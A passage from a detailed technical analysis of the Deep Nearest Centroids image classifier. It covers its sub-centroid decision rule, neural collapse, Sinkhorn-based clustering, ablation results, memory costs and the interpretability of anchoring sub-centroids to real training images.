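Wang and colleagues call their rule "winner-takes-all". This makes the decision easy to report by naming the winning sub-centroid and the runner-up, which is the best one from any other class. ProtoPNet, in contrast, adds up scores from many prototypes.

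Goto and colleagues object that the rule ignores useful evidence. An image may resemble two sub-centroids of its class almost equally, but only the nearer one affects the score, and training adjusts the backbone to bring the image closer to that one alone. They instead replace the sub-centroids of each class with ten learned directions at right angles to one another. The score of a class is, up to a constant, the sum of the squares of all positive similarities between the image and the class's directions.

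The two rules can disagree. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 to two directions of class A, and 0.8 to one direction of class B, with all others at zero. Under the winner-takes-all rule, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Under the rule of Goto and colleagues, A wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Their rule uses more of the evidence, but its directions are weights learned freely in training, not averages of images. Goto and colleagues note that the directions tend to lie at the edges of a class's features, whereas sub-centroids lie in the middle of groups. They can display the training images closest to each direction, such as birds perching on a branch, but the direction was not trained to represent those images.

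### In what sense the model is nonparametric

Wang and colleagues describe Deep Nearest Centroids as nonparametric. This is true of the classifier in one respect: the model computes each sub-centroid by clustering and averaging features, and gradient descent never adjusts the sub-centroids directly. To add a class, one can run its images through the backbone and average the resulting features, without fitting any new weights.

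Everything before that step is parametric. With ResNet-50, the backbone has about 23.5 million learned parameters, and training adjusts them so that the backbone maps images close to sub-centroids of their own class. The sub-centroids are averages of the backbone's output, so training changes them indirectly by changing the backbone.

In statistics, "nonparametric" usually describes a method whose size can grow with the data, such as k-nearest neighbours, but Deep Nearest Centroids keeps 4,000 vectors whether ImageNet has one million images or ten million. The parameter counts in the paper can also mislead. ResNet-50 is listed with 25.56 million learnable parameters when it has a softmax layer and 23.51 million when it uses Deep Nearest Centroids, which removes that layer's weights and biases. But a working copy of the Deep Nearest Centroids model must also store the sub-centroids, which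 contain 2,048 numbers each and 8.2 million in total, so it takes up more space than the softmax version.

Computing prototypes under cosine similarity removes one known bias. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) reports that the length of a softmax weight vector correlates with the number of training images in its class. A longer vector produces larger scores, which can favour common classes over rare ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a longer vector does not raise a class's score. Plain class means gave promising results on such unbalanced data, although the paper's own method learns the prototypes.

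### The objection from neural collapse

An ordinary softmax network may end up using almost the same rule without anyone having designed it to. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network already labels every training image correctly. Across three network architectures and seven datasets, they measured four related changes, which they named neural collapse:

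- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards the mean of that class, so that variation within the class disappears.
- The class means spread out evenly. Measured from the average of all class means, they have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as large as possible. With C classes the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and just over 90° for 1,000.
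- The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as its mean.
- The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The last change follows from the others, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes. By the formula for squared distance, the nearest mean m has the largest value of m·x − ½‖m‖². If all means have the same length, the second term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean has the largest m·x. If each weight vector is also a fixed multiple of its mean and the biases are equal, the class with the nearest mean has the largest softmax score.

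*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites evidence that collapse also occurs when networks minimise squared error instead of the usual softmax loss. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) applies the link between weights and means, using the last layer's weight vectors as a practical substitute for the class means.

This weakens the contrast between an opaque softmax layer and a transparent centroid rule. If a softmax network has fully collapsed, its owner can compute the class means after training, show a user the distance from an image to each mean, and get the same label as the network. Rudin's objection that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong would no longer apply, because the explanation would always match the model.

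Collapse is a limit that training approaches, however, so a trained network may not reach it. *Linguistic Collapse* lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among the conditions for collapse. Large photograph collections contain some wrong labels, and many training runs stop earlier. Spacing the means of 1,000 classes evenly also requires at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048, but the Swin-S transformer that Wang and colleagues also tested has 768, so its class means cannot reach the ideal arrangement. Kothapalli's (2022) review, *Neural Collapse*, concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand how networks reach this state or what follows from it. Deep Nearest Centroids, by definition, gives every image the label of its nearest sub-centroid at every stage of training.

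### What several sub-centroids add

The more important difference is that several sub-centroids are useful only if the features of a class stay spread out. In a fully collapsed network, all goldfinch photographs have the same feature vector, so four goldfinch sub-centroids would lie on the same point and be no better than one. The decision rule does not guarantee this spread, so it has to be tested.

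With a ResNet-101 backbone on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues got 77.31% accuracy from one centroid per class, 77.52% from a softmax layer and 77.80% from four sub-centroids per class. The single centroid does nearly as well as softmax, as one would expect if the two rules were similar. But each figure comes from a separately trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how often the two rules would choose the same class given the same features.

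Tests with coarse labels give stronger evidence. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, such as "large carnivores", which includes lions and tigers. Goto and colleagues trained networks on the 20 group labels only, then checked whether each test image and its nearest training image belonged to the same one of the 100 classes. With ResNet-50, the classes matched 53.04% of the time using features from softmax training and 68.70% using those from Deep Nearest Centroids. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar gap, 53.22% against 67.46%. The two models were about equally accurate on the 20 groups, so the difference lies in how well their features separate the classes within a group.

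The softmax result also shows that collapse had not erased these differences. If all large carnivores had shared one feature vector, the lookup would have picked among five classes at random and been right about 17% of the time. However, the test depends only on which image is nearest, not on how near it is. A class could have shrunk to a tiny cluster and still have its lions on one side and its tigers on the other. The result is therefore better evidence of what information the features keep than of how far collapse has gone.

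Neither Wang and colleagues nor Goto and colleagues discuss neural collapse. A simple, direct test would be to compute the class means of a trained softmax network and count how many new images get the same label from the nearest mean as from the softmax layer. If the two agreed on nearly all of them, the case for Deep Nearest Centroids would depend much less on its use of distances than on its several sub-centroids per class and the option of tying them to real photographs.

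### Other classifiers with several centres

The use of several means per class predates Deep Nearest Centroids. The documentation page for the pyDML software library, *Nearest Class with Multiple Centroids (NCMC)*, traces one version to a 2012 paper by Thomas Mensink and colleagues. NCMC splits each class with k-means, a standard clustering method, and gives a new image the label of the nearest centroid. It learns a transformation of existing features that makes this rule work better, whereas Deep Nearest Centroids trains the whole backbone. During training, NCMC also adds up the probabilities of all centroids in a class, as *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* explains, so the more distant centroids still contribute.

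Samantha Guerriero, Barbara Caputo and Mensink published DeepNCM, an earlier deep network, in 2018. Wang and colleagues blame its weak results on its use of a single centroid per class. They also criticize it for estimating each class mean from the small batch of images in a training step.

Two other models learn their centres as free weights. SoftTriple (2019) gives each class several centres to distinguish fine-grained categories, and scores a class by a weighted average of the similarities in which closer centres weigh more. Sub-center ArcFace (2020) trains face recognition systems with several centres per person and keeps only the largest cosine similarity. Deep Nearest Centroids uses the same formula, but for a different purpose. *Generating Multi-Center Classifier via Conditional Gaussian Distribution* (Zhang and Gong, 2024) describes Sub-center ArcFace as a way to deal with noisy face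 datasets, because mislabelled photographs can gather around a minor centre and leave the main one clean. A sub-centroid can likewise represent a group of labelling errors, which may be useful for a user to see.

Zhang and Gong's classifier uses several centres only during training. It treats each class's weight vector as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, learns the distribution's width, and draws two extra centres from it. Half of each image's label goes to the original centre, and the other half is split between the extra ones. The extra centres are dropped after training, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier. This still raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points, so some of the benefit of several centres may come from better features rather than from having more centres to compare at the end.

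| Classifier | Centres per class in use | Where they come from | Score of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNCM | 1 | Mean of image features | Closeness to the mean |
| SoftTriple | Several | Learned weights | Weighted average of similarities |
| Sub-center ArcFace | Several, in training | Learned weights | Largest cosine similarity |
| Goto and colleagues | 10 | Learned directions at right angles | Sum of squared positive similarities |
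| Zhang and Gong | 1 | Learned weights | Dot product |
| Deep Nearest Centroids | 4 on ImageNet | Means of image clusters | Largest cosine similarity |

The model most similar to Deep Nearest Centroids was built for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. Tianfei Zhou and Wenguan Wang, who also co-wrote Deep Nearest Centroids, published it with colleagues in 2022 as a "prototype view" of the task. It already represented each class by several cluster means and gave each pixel the label of the nearest mean. Computing these means is easier for pixels than for whole images, because a few street scenes contain thousands of "road" and "car" pixels, while a batch of 256 ImageNet photographs cannot contain even one example of each of the 1,000 classes.

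## How the sub-centroids are found during training

Each training step changes the backbone, which shifts the features that the sub-centroids average and makes the old averages slightly wrong. Recomputing them exactly would take a pass through all of ImageNet after every step, and one pass (an epoch) contains about 5,000 steps. Wang and colleagues instead keep running estimates and correct them a little at each step.

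### One training step

With ResNet on ImageNet, a step goes as follows:

1. The backbone turns a batch of 256 images into 256 feature vectors.
2. The model multiplies each feature vector with all 4,000 current sub-centroids and keeps the highest score in each class.
3. It computes the loss from these 1,000 scores, and gradient descent adjusts the backbone.
4. Within each class, a clustering algorithm divides the features, including some stored from earlier batches, among the four sub-centroids.
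5. Each sub-centroid moves 0.1% of the way towards the mean of its cluster.

The paper's main text gives a batch size of 16 for ImageNet, but the appendix lists eight GPUs with 32 images each. The name of the configuration file in Wang and colleagues' official repository matches the appendix.

According to comments in the paper's pseudo-code, only correctly classified images count towards the mean in the fifth step. The main text does not mention this condition. It would keep many confusing photographs out of the averages. It would also make it harder for a group of mislabelled photographs to get its own sub-centroid, at least until the backbone has learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

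### What the loss changes

The loss is the cross-entropy that softmax classifiers use, with similarities in place of learned scores. Write s(c) for the highest cosine similarity between the image and any sub-centroid of class c, and y for the correct class. Then

loss = −log( exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(c)) )

where the sum runs over all classes. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the loss is zero only if this probability is 1.

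The loss treats the sub-centroids as constants, so gradients flow only into the backbone. The clustering needs no gradients, and OpenMMLab's *distributed sinkhorn*, a public implementation of the same algorithm, disables gradient computation.

Differentiating the loss shows how training moves an image. Write n(c) for the sub-centroid of class c closest to the image and π(c) for the probability of class c. Leaving aside the rescaling to unit length, gradient descent moves the feature vector in the direction

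(1 − π(y)) n(y) − Σ π(c) n(c)

with the sum over the wrong classes only. If a goldfinch gets a probability of 0.7 for "goldfinch" and 0.2 for "warbler", training pulls it towards the nearest goldfinch sub-centroid with a weight of 0.3 and pushes it away from the nearest warbler sub-centroid with a weight of 0.2.

The other three goldfinch sub-centroids do not appear in this formula, so nothing in the loss keeps the sub-centroids of a class apart. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the same main loss for segmentation in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, but consider it insufficient for this reason. They add one term that pushes a pixel away from every prototype except the one the clustering assigned it to, including the others of its own class, and another that directly reduces its distance to the assigned prototype. Deep Nearest Centroids uses neither term, so its clustering step has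 to keep the sub-centroids distinct.

### A missing scale factor

With 1,000 classes, the loss as printed cannot produce a probability anywhere near 0.7. If features and sub-centroids both have length 1, every score lies between −1 and 1. In the best imaginable case, the correct class scores 1 and the other 999 score −1. The probability of the correct class is then

e / (e + 999/e) ≈ 0.0073

and the loss is 4.91. Guessing at random gives 6.91. Even 4.91 is out of reach in practice, because the sub-centroids of 999 different classes would all have to point the same way. If they lie at right angles to the image instead, the loss is 5.91.

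The lower limit depends on the number of classes. It is 0.80 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 3.05 for the 150 classes of ADE20K.

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so it can be high even when the loss is high. But a high loss does weaken the training signal. The pull towards the correct sub-centroid has a weight of more than 0.99 for every image, even one that is already well placed. The push away from a wrong class with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 2.5 times as strong as the push from one with a similarity of 0, so the classes that the model confuses get little extra weight in training. Multiplying all scores by 10 before the softmax would largely remove the problem. If the wrong classes had a similarity of 0, the loss could then fall to 0.04.

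Wang and colleagues do not state a scale factor. Their pseudo-code passes the dot products straight to the cross-entropy function, and they mention neither a scale nor normalisation in their repository's instructions. The trained model may have had a scale factor that the paper omits, or its features may not have had unit length when it computed the loss. A third possibility is that the sub-centroids were sums rather than means, because the pseudo-code adds up the features in a cluster without dividing by their number, although the formula in the text uses the mean. Summing would produce long sub-centroids and so larger scores.

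Related methods do have a scale. Zhou and colleagues divide the similarities by a "temperature" in the first of their two extra loss terms, but not in their main loss, where class distances run from −1 to 1. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmselfsup.models.heads.swav_head* implements SwAV, a method for learning features without labels, and also has a temperature setting separate from the one in its clustering.

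The scaling of the scores can greatly affect accuracy. Goto and colleagues multiply their classifier's scores by 50. When they lowered the factor to 10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.53% to 79.30%. In their test with coarse labels, the result fell from 70.94% to 55.33%, close to that of an ordinary softmax network. A factor of 100 also reduced both results. Anyone who rebuilds Deep Nearest Centroids from the paper alone would have to guess this setting, which may affect how much variety the features keep within a class.

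### Dividing a class among its sub-centroids

The clustering step starts with the N available features of one class and its K sub-centroids. Write s(k, n) for the similarity between sub-centroid k and image n, and let q(k, n) be 1 if image n belongs to cluster k and 0 if it does not. The aim is to make the total similarity

Σ q(k, n) s(k, n)

as large as possible, with each image in exactly one cluster. Without further conditions, each image simply goes to its nearest sub-centroid.

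This simple rule can leave most of a class's sub-centroids unused. Suppose one goldfinch sub-centroid starts out closer to all the goldfinches than the other three are. It gets every image and moves towards their mean, while the others get none and stay where they are. At the next step it is even closer to the goldfinches on average, and the class effectively has one centroid.

Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring each cluster to hold N/K images. This turns the task into an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from suppliers to warehouses for the most profit. Each image supplies one unit, each sub-centroid has room for N/K units, and the similarity is the profit per unit shipped. Images may be split between clusters, so q can be a fraction. If N/K is a whole number, at least one of the best solutions splits no images, so allowing fractions doesn't change the maximum total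 similarity. But solving the problem exactly for 1,000 classes at every step would be slow.

A small extra term makes it fast. As Zhou and colleagues write the problem out, the total similarity gets a bonus of ε times the entropy of the assignment, −Σ q log q, which is larger when the images are spread more evenly between clusters. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero, with one multiplier for each cluster size and one for each image, gives

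q(k, n) = α(k) · exp(s(k, n)/ε) · β(n)

The exponentials are known, so only the K numbers α and the N numbers β remain to be found. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds them by rescaling a table with one row per sub-centroid and one column per image. It first scales each row so that every cluster has the same total, then scales each column so that every image adds up to 1. Scaling the columns slightly changes the row totals, so the algorithm repeats both steps. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.05 and three rounds, which are also the defaults in OpenMMLab's code for SwAV. Each image then goes entirely to the cluster with its largest share.

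### Four images and two clusters

Take four photographs of one class, all closer to the first of two sub-centroids.

| Image | Similarity to first | Similarity to second | Share of first after one round | Share of first after three rounds | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | First |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 | First |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.37 | Second |
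| 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.18 | Second |

Dividing the similarities by 0.05 and taking exponentials gives large numbers. Only their ratios matter, so the second row can be written as all 1s, which makes the first row 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Each cluster should hold two images, so the algorithm scales both rows to a total of 2. The first row becomes 1.29, 0.47, 0.17 and 0.06, and the second becomes 0.5 four times. Each column must then add up to 1, so the first cluster's share of image 1 is 1.29/(1.29 + 0.5) = 0.72.

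If the algorithm stopped here, image 2 would fall just short of one half and the clusters would have one and three images. Two more rounds correct this, and images 3 and 4, which are closer to the first sub-centroid by the smallest margins, go to the second. The second sub-centroid moves towards them, and over many steps it can become the closer of the two.

In the meantime, the clustering and the loss match these images to different sub-centroids. The clustering uses image 3 to move the second sub-centroid, but the loss still pulls image 3 towards the first, because the loss depends only on which sub-centroid is nearest.

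A smaller ε brings the assignments closer to all-or-nothing but slows convergence. With ε = 0.01, the exact solution would give the first cluster 92% of image 2, but after three rounds the share is still only 23%, so the clusters would have one and three images. In practice the setting made little difference. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues got an accuracy of 76.34% for ε = 0.01, 76.49% for 0.05 and 76.40% for 0.1.

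### One common and one rare appearance

Real classes rarely divide into equal parts. Suppose a class has 90 photographs of live crabs, 10 of crabs on a plate, and two sub-centroids. Clusters of equal size must have 50 images each, so even if all 10 plated crabs fall in one cluster, it also contains 40 live ones. If the features of the two groups are at right angles, the mean of that cluster lies 14° from the live crabs and 76° from the plated ones, and a plated crab has a similarity of only 0.24 to its nearest sub-centroid. With four clusters of 25, this similarity can rise to 0.55. A rare appearance can have its own sub-centroid only if it makes up at least 1/K of the class, which is a quarter on ImageNet.

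The rule requires this, but three rounds of rescaling may not be enough to enforce it. For example, suppose three images of live crabs lie at −10°, 0° and 10° on a circle and an image of a plated crab lies at 90°, with sub-centroids at 0° and 90°. The exact solution moves the image at 10° into the plated crab's cluster, whose mean shifts to 50°. After three rounds, the first cluster still has three images and the second has one. Each further round reduces the odds that the image at 10° is assigned to the first cluster by at most a factor of three. These odds start in the millions, so the change would take more than a dozen rounds.

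The rule therefore has the most effect when the similarities differ by amounts comparable to ε, as when two sub-centroids are still close together, which is also when collapse is most likely. Groups that are already far apart can keep unequal sizes. For classes in between, the outcome depends on details that Wang and colleagues do not report, such as the final cluster sizes. Four sub-centroids for a class do not necessarily each represent a quarter of its photographs, and they may not include every unusual appearance.

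### Slow averages and a memory of past features

The fifth step replaces each sub-centroid p by

μ p + (1 − μ) m

where m is the mean of the features newly assigned to it and μ, the momentum, is 0.999. Half of the old value remains after about 690 updates. A sub-centroid is thus a weighted average over many recent batches, with the newest counting most, and it changes slowly even if one batch contains odd photographs.

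The average is always slightly out of date, because the backbone has changed since it processed the earlier images. Goto and colleagues criticise the fixed step size for this reason. The backbone's learning rate falls during training (by a factor of ten after epochs 30, 60 and 90 in their ResNet runs), but the step size for the sub-centroids stays the same. The mismatch should do most harm early in training, when the features change fastest. Later, the backbone changes so little that the sub-centroids have time to catch up.

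Momentum does not solve the problem of small batches. In a batch of 256 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, about 774 classes have no image. Nearly nine in ten of the classes that do appear have only one, and only about one batch in seven contains a class with four or more. A single image cannot be clustered usefully, because the equal-size rule assigns a quarter of it to each of the four sub-centroids regardless of similarity. The four therefore tie, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

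Wang and colleagues therefore store the features of the last 1,000 batches in a memory and cluster them together with the new ones. The memory holds 256,000 features, equivalent to a fifth of ImageNet, with an average of 256 per class and 64 per sub-centroid. The oldest features come from the backbone as it was 1,000 steps earlier. For the Swin transformers, the memory holds 500 batches.

Segmentation needs no memory because a batch of 16 images from ADE20K provides 65,536 pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that clustering 10,000 pixels into ten prototypes takes 2.5 milliseconds.

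### Which of these choices affect accuracy

Wang and colleagues varied the main settings one at a time with a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. They ran the softmax model and the standard version of Deep Nearest Centroids three times each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

| Sub-centroids per class | Memory in batches | Momentum μ | Top-1 accuracy |
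|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 77.80% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 77.68% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 77.54% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 77.31% |
| 4 | 900 | 0.999 | 77.75% |
| 4 | 700 | 0.999 | 77.58% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.999 | 77.49% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.9999 | 77.31% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 77.33% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 76.41% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 73.82% |
| Softmax layer | – | – | 77.52% |

On ImageNet, using one centroid per class is slightly less accurate than softmax, using two is equally accurate, and using three or four is slightly more accurate. Accuracy was still rising at four, where Wang and colleagues ran out of GPU memory, so the best number for ImageNet is unknown. They could test more sub-centroids for segmentation on ADE20K, where mIoU rose from 43.2% with one to 44.3% with ten, then fell to 44.0% with twenty. They suggest that too many clusters pick up insignificant patterns.

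A fixed number per class is also crude, since some classes vary more than others. Wang and colleagues tried giving each class between one and four sub-centroids according to its number of training images, and ResNet-50's accuracy went from 76.49% to 76.55%. This difference is within the noise, but the test had little chance of showing a larger one, because classes have at most 1,300 images and about 1,281 on average, so at most 13% of them can have had fewer than the 1,159 needed for four sub-centroids. The number of images is also a poor measure of how much a class varies.

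Momentum has by far the largest effect. With μ = 0, each update replaces the old sub-centroid with the latest estimate, and accuracy drops by four points. Wang and colleagues describe this setting as using only the sub-centroids of the current batch, which on ImageNet would often mean a single photograph. Too much momentum also lowers accuracy. At 0.9999, the old value's weight takes about 6,900 updates to fall by half, so the average lags further behind the backbone.

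The memory matters much less. Without it, the model still reaches 77.49%, practically the same as softmax, even though most of its clustering must then be arbitrary. This result weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the earlier network DeepNCM cannot handle ImageNet because it computes its means batch by batch. It suggests that a slow running average mostly solves this problem, and that the memory adds about 0.3 points.

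Shorter feature vectors can leave room to store more features. Reducing the vector length from 2,048 to 1,280 numbers raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.49% to 76.61%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to storing more, shorter features. But accuracy was 76.28% with 1,024 numbers, so the relationship between vector length and accuracy is unclear.

They also replaced the Sinkhorn clustering with k-means, using ResNet-50 on the two smaller datasets.

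| Dataset | Clustering | Top-1 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | k-means | 93.88% | 4.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinkhorn | 95.78% | 2.5 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | k-means | 77.86% | 16.3 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | Sinkhorn | 79.91% | 3.7 hours |

The k-means version is about two points worse on both datasets and also falls below the softmax results in the same paper. K-means has no equal-size rule, but that may not explain the whole gap. The paper does not explain how the k-means version chose its starting points or how often it ran, and either could account for part of it. A better test would keep the Sinkhorn version's schedule and remove only the equal-size rule, so that each image goes to its nearest sub-centroid. Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

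### The cost in time and GPU memory

Training Deep Nearest Centroids on ImageNet takes about 5% longer than training with a softmax layer, but it uses much more GPU memory. Goto and colleagues measured 2.99 GB per GPU for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 24.58 GB for Deep Nearest Centroids with four sub-centroids per class. Their own classifier, which stores no past features, needed 3.32 GB. On 40 GB GPUs, they could not train Deep Nearest Centroids with ten sub-centroids per class on ImageNet, or measure the Swin versions at all.

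GPU memory use rises with both the number of sub-centroids and the number of stored batches. Wang and colleagues measured an increase from 16.07 to 26.31 GB per GPU when going from one sub-centroid per class to four, and from 11.88 to 26.35 GB when going from 400 stored batches to 1,000. The 256,000 features stored in 1,000 batches take up only about 2.1 GB at four bytes per number. Most of the rest is presumably taken up by intermediate results, such as the table of similarities between those features and 4,000 sub-centroids, which takes 4.1 GB per copy. A more efficient implementation might therefore use less memory without changing the method.

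## Using real training images as sub-centroids

After training on ImageNet, Deep Nearest Centroids has 4,000 sub-centroids, each an average over hundreds of photographs. Users can't view these averages because the model has no decoder to turn them into pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each average with the feature vector of one real training image, called an anchored sub-centroid. Another option is to make the prototype itself an image. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) does this for documents drawn as coloured pixels, which improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

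### Replacing an average with a photograph

Wang and colleagues tested anchoring with a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. They trained it normally for the first 90 epochs, then replaced each sub-centroid with the feature vector of the training image that had the highest cosine similarity to it. For the last ten epochs, these images stayed fixed and clustering no longer updated the sub-centroids. The sub-centroids changed only because the backbone was still learning and produced slightly different features for the same images.

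The closest image is a sensible representative of its cluster. Let m be the mean of N feature vectors x(1), …, x(N) of length 1, and let a be the feature vector of the chosen image, also of length 1. The average similarity between the images in the cluster and the chosen one is

(1/N) Σ x(n)·a = m·a = ‖m‖ cos(m, a)

so the image closest to the mean is also the one most similar, on average, to the rest of its cluster.

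Anchoring lowers the images' average similarity to their sub-centroid. By the same formula, their average similarity to the mean is ‖m‖, and anchoring multiplies it by cos(m, a). If ‖m‖ is 0.8 and the closest image has a similarity of 0.9 to the mean, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.72. An unusual background or camera angle mostly cancels out in an average of 320 photographs but remains in the features of a single one. The last ten epochs can recover some of the lost similarity, because the training loss now pulls images towards the anchored photographs. ProtoPNet's projection makes a similar replacement for image regions.

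Wang and colleagues leave out some details needed to repeat the experiment. They do not say how often they recompute the features of the anchored images. Doing so at every step would mean running 4,000 extra images through the backbone for each batch of 256, about 16 times the batch size. They also do not say whether two sub-centroids of a class may be anchored to the same image. The instructions in their code repository include a command for training the standard model but not the anchored version.

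### The cost in accuracy

| Classifier on ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-centroids as means | 76.49% | 0.09 | 93.08% |
| Sub-centroids as real images | 76.37% | Not reported | 93.04% |
| Softmax layer | 76.20% | 0.10 | 93.01% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class is among the model's first five choices. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the anchored model gets about 60 fewer right than the unanchored model but about 85 more than softmax.

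Wang and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as marginal, and the figures support this. The comparison with softmax is less certain. If the anchored result comes from a single run that varies as much as the others, chance alone would often produce differences of 0.1 points between it and the three-run averages, so a gap of 0.17 points would be weak evidence at best.

Wang and colleagues report the anchored version for one backbone and one dataset. They also don't report its accuracy just after the swap at epoch 90. That figure would show whether the photographs were good substitutes from the start or the backbone had to adapt to them.

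### What the IF–THEN rules contain

Wang and colleagues also write the model's decisions as IF–THEN rules. They take this format from xDNN, an earlier classifier described in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* (Angelov and Soares, 2019). Its prototypes are real training images from the start, chosen where the training data are densest.

The goose class has four sub-centroids, each a training photograph. The model classifies a new image as a goose if the image is more similar to any one of these photographs than to every sub-centroid of every other class. ImageNet has 999 other classes with four sub-centroids each, so checking one photograph takes 3,996 comparisons, and the full rule for the class contains 15,984. The paper's figure of the goose rule shows eight of these comparisons and replaces the rest with dots.

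The full IF–THEN rule is far too long to read, but it is equivalent to choosing the class of the most similar stored image. At least one goose photograph is more similar to the input than all 3,996 photographs from other classes exactly when the most similar photograph overall is of a goose. The IF–THEN form therefore adds nothing to this shorter rule. Its conditions also differ from what people usually expect of a readable rule, such as "IF the bird has a long neck". Each condition compares two similarities in feature space, which a user cannot evaluate without running the backbone.

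The short form has an advantage over models that add up evidence. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) examines how many prototypes an explanation must list before it guarantees the decision. In its example, a ProtoPNet model with five prototypes distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins. The prototype for a royal penguin's beak has the highest similarity score, 8, and "royal penguin" wins by 115 to 47. If the scores of two emperor prototypes rise from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7, the beak still has the highest score, so an explanation that lists only the top prototype stays the same, but "emperor penguin" now wins by 137 to 115.

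Soria and colleagues then trained ProtoPNet models on seven datasets and added prototypes to each explanation, from the highest score down, until no other class could win. This took 239 prototypes on average for the CUB-200-2011 birds and 25 for photographs of cars. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was the only dataset on which ten were usually enough. By the same standard, Deep Nearest Centroids needs one, because knowing which stored image scored highest is enough to settle the class.

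### What a user sees

To illustrate a single decision, Wang and colleagues show the test image beside four stored photographs, the closest sub-centroids from the four highest-scoring classes. Each photograph has a percentage that they call a normalised similarity.

The display leaves out the other 996 classes, which aren't needed to check which class won. It also leaves out the winning class's other three sub-centroids, which a user would need to judge how much the answer depends on one photograph. If someone found that the winning photograph was mislabelled and deleted it, the class would be represented by its next-closest photograph, which might still beat every rival or might lose to the runner-up. The model can compute the new answer exactly, but a user can't predict it from the four pictures.

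In the first example, the model correctly labels a photograph of a toucan. The user can see which stored toucan image it matched and that the third and fourth classes scored only 0.00005% and 0.000006%, but not whether the match came from the bill, the plumage or the surroundings.

In the second example, the test image shows a kuvasz, a large white dog breed, but the model labels it "white wolf". The closest white wolf photograph gets 50.7%, the closest kuvasz photograph 48.1%, and the next two classes 1.1% and 0.0008%. This display is more useful because it shows that the correct class came a close second and which two photographs scored almost the same. A person who knows dogs could compare the three pictures and overrule the model.

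Anchoring adds only the pair of photographs here, since a softmax classifier could also have reported a near-tie between the two classes. The photographs may suggest an explanation, such as the white fur, but they do not confirm it. Wang and colleagues show more near-ties in the appendix, including 51.3% to 48.2% and 51.0% to 47.2%. They do not report how often the model is wrong when the margin is this small, so a user cannot tell from these examples how far to trust a narrow margin.

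The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how it normalises the similarities. Its loss formula omits a scale factor, and without one, softmax could give one class at most about 7.4 times the share of another. "White wolf" has roughly 60,000 times the share of the fourth class, so if the percentages are softmax probabilities, the trained model must have scaled up its similarities in some way.

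The 0.0008% shown to a user for the fourth class could reflect very different similarities, depending on the scale factor. With a factor of 10, the cosine similarity of the class's photograph would be 1.1 lower than the white wolf's, so its feature vector would be nearly unrelated to the test image's or even point away from it. With a factor of 50, the gap would be only 0.22, and the photograph could be quite similar to the test image. Showing the raw cosine similarities next to the percentages would remove this ambiguity.

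### Showing photographs for a model that uses averages

The standard model could also display the training image closest to each sub-centroid, without losing accuracy as anchoring does. But the model would not have compared the test image with those training images, and they could suggest the wrong answer.

Suppose again that feature vectors lie on a circle. Class A has a sub-centroid at 0°, and the closest training image to it is at −5°. Class B has a sub-centroid at 30°, and its closest training image is at 27°. A test image at 14° is 14° from A's sub-centroid and 16° from B's, so the model classifies it as A. But the test image is 19° from the training image displayed for A and only 13° from the one displayed for B. A user who could perfectly judge its similarity to the displayed images would expect B.

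Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, give bounds that show how large the discrepancy can be. If the test image has a cosine similarity of s to the sub-centroid, and the sub-centroid has a similarity of t to the displayed photograph, the similarity between the test image and the photograph lies between

st − √(1 − s²) √(1 − t²) and st + √(1 − s²) √(1 − t²)

For s = 0.8 and t = 0.9, the similarity to the displayed photograph can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Anchoring makes t equal to 1, and both bounds become s, so the similarity to the displayed photograph is the one the model used.

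Some recent models still use the approximation. *ProtoSolo* (2025) describes a part-based classifier that leaves its prototypes as free vectors, because replacing them with real features caused abrupt changes that hurt performance. To display a prototype, the classifier finds the most similar features in the training set and shows the image region they came from.

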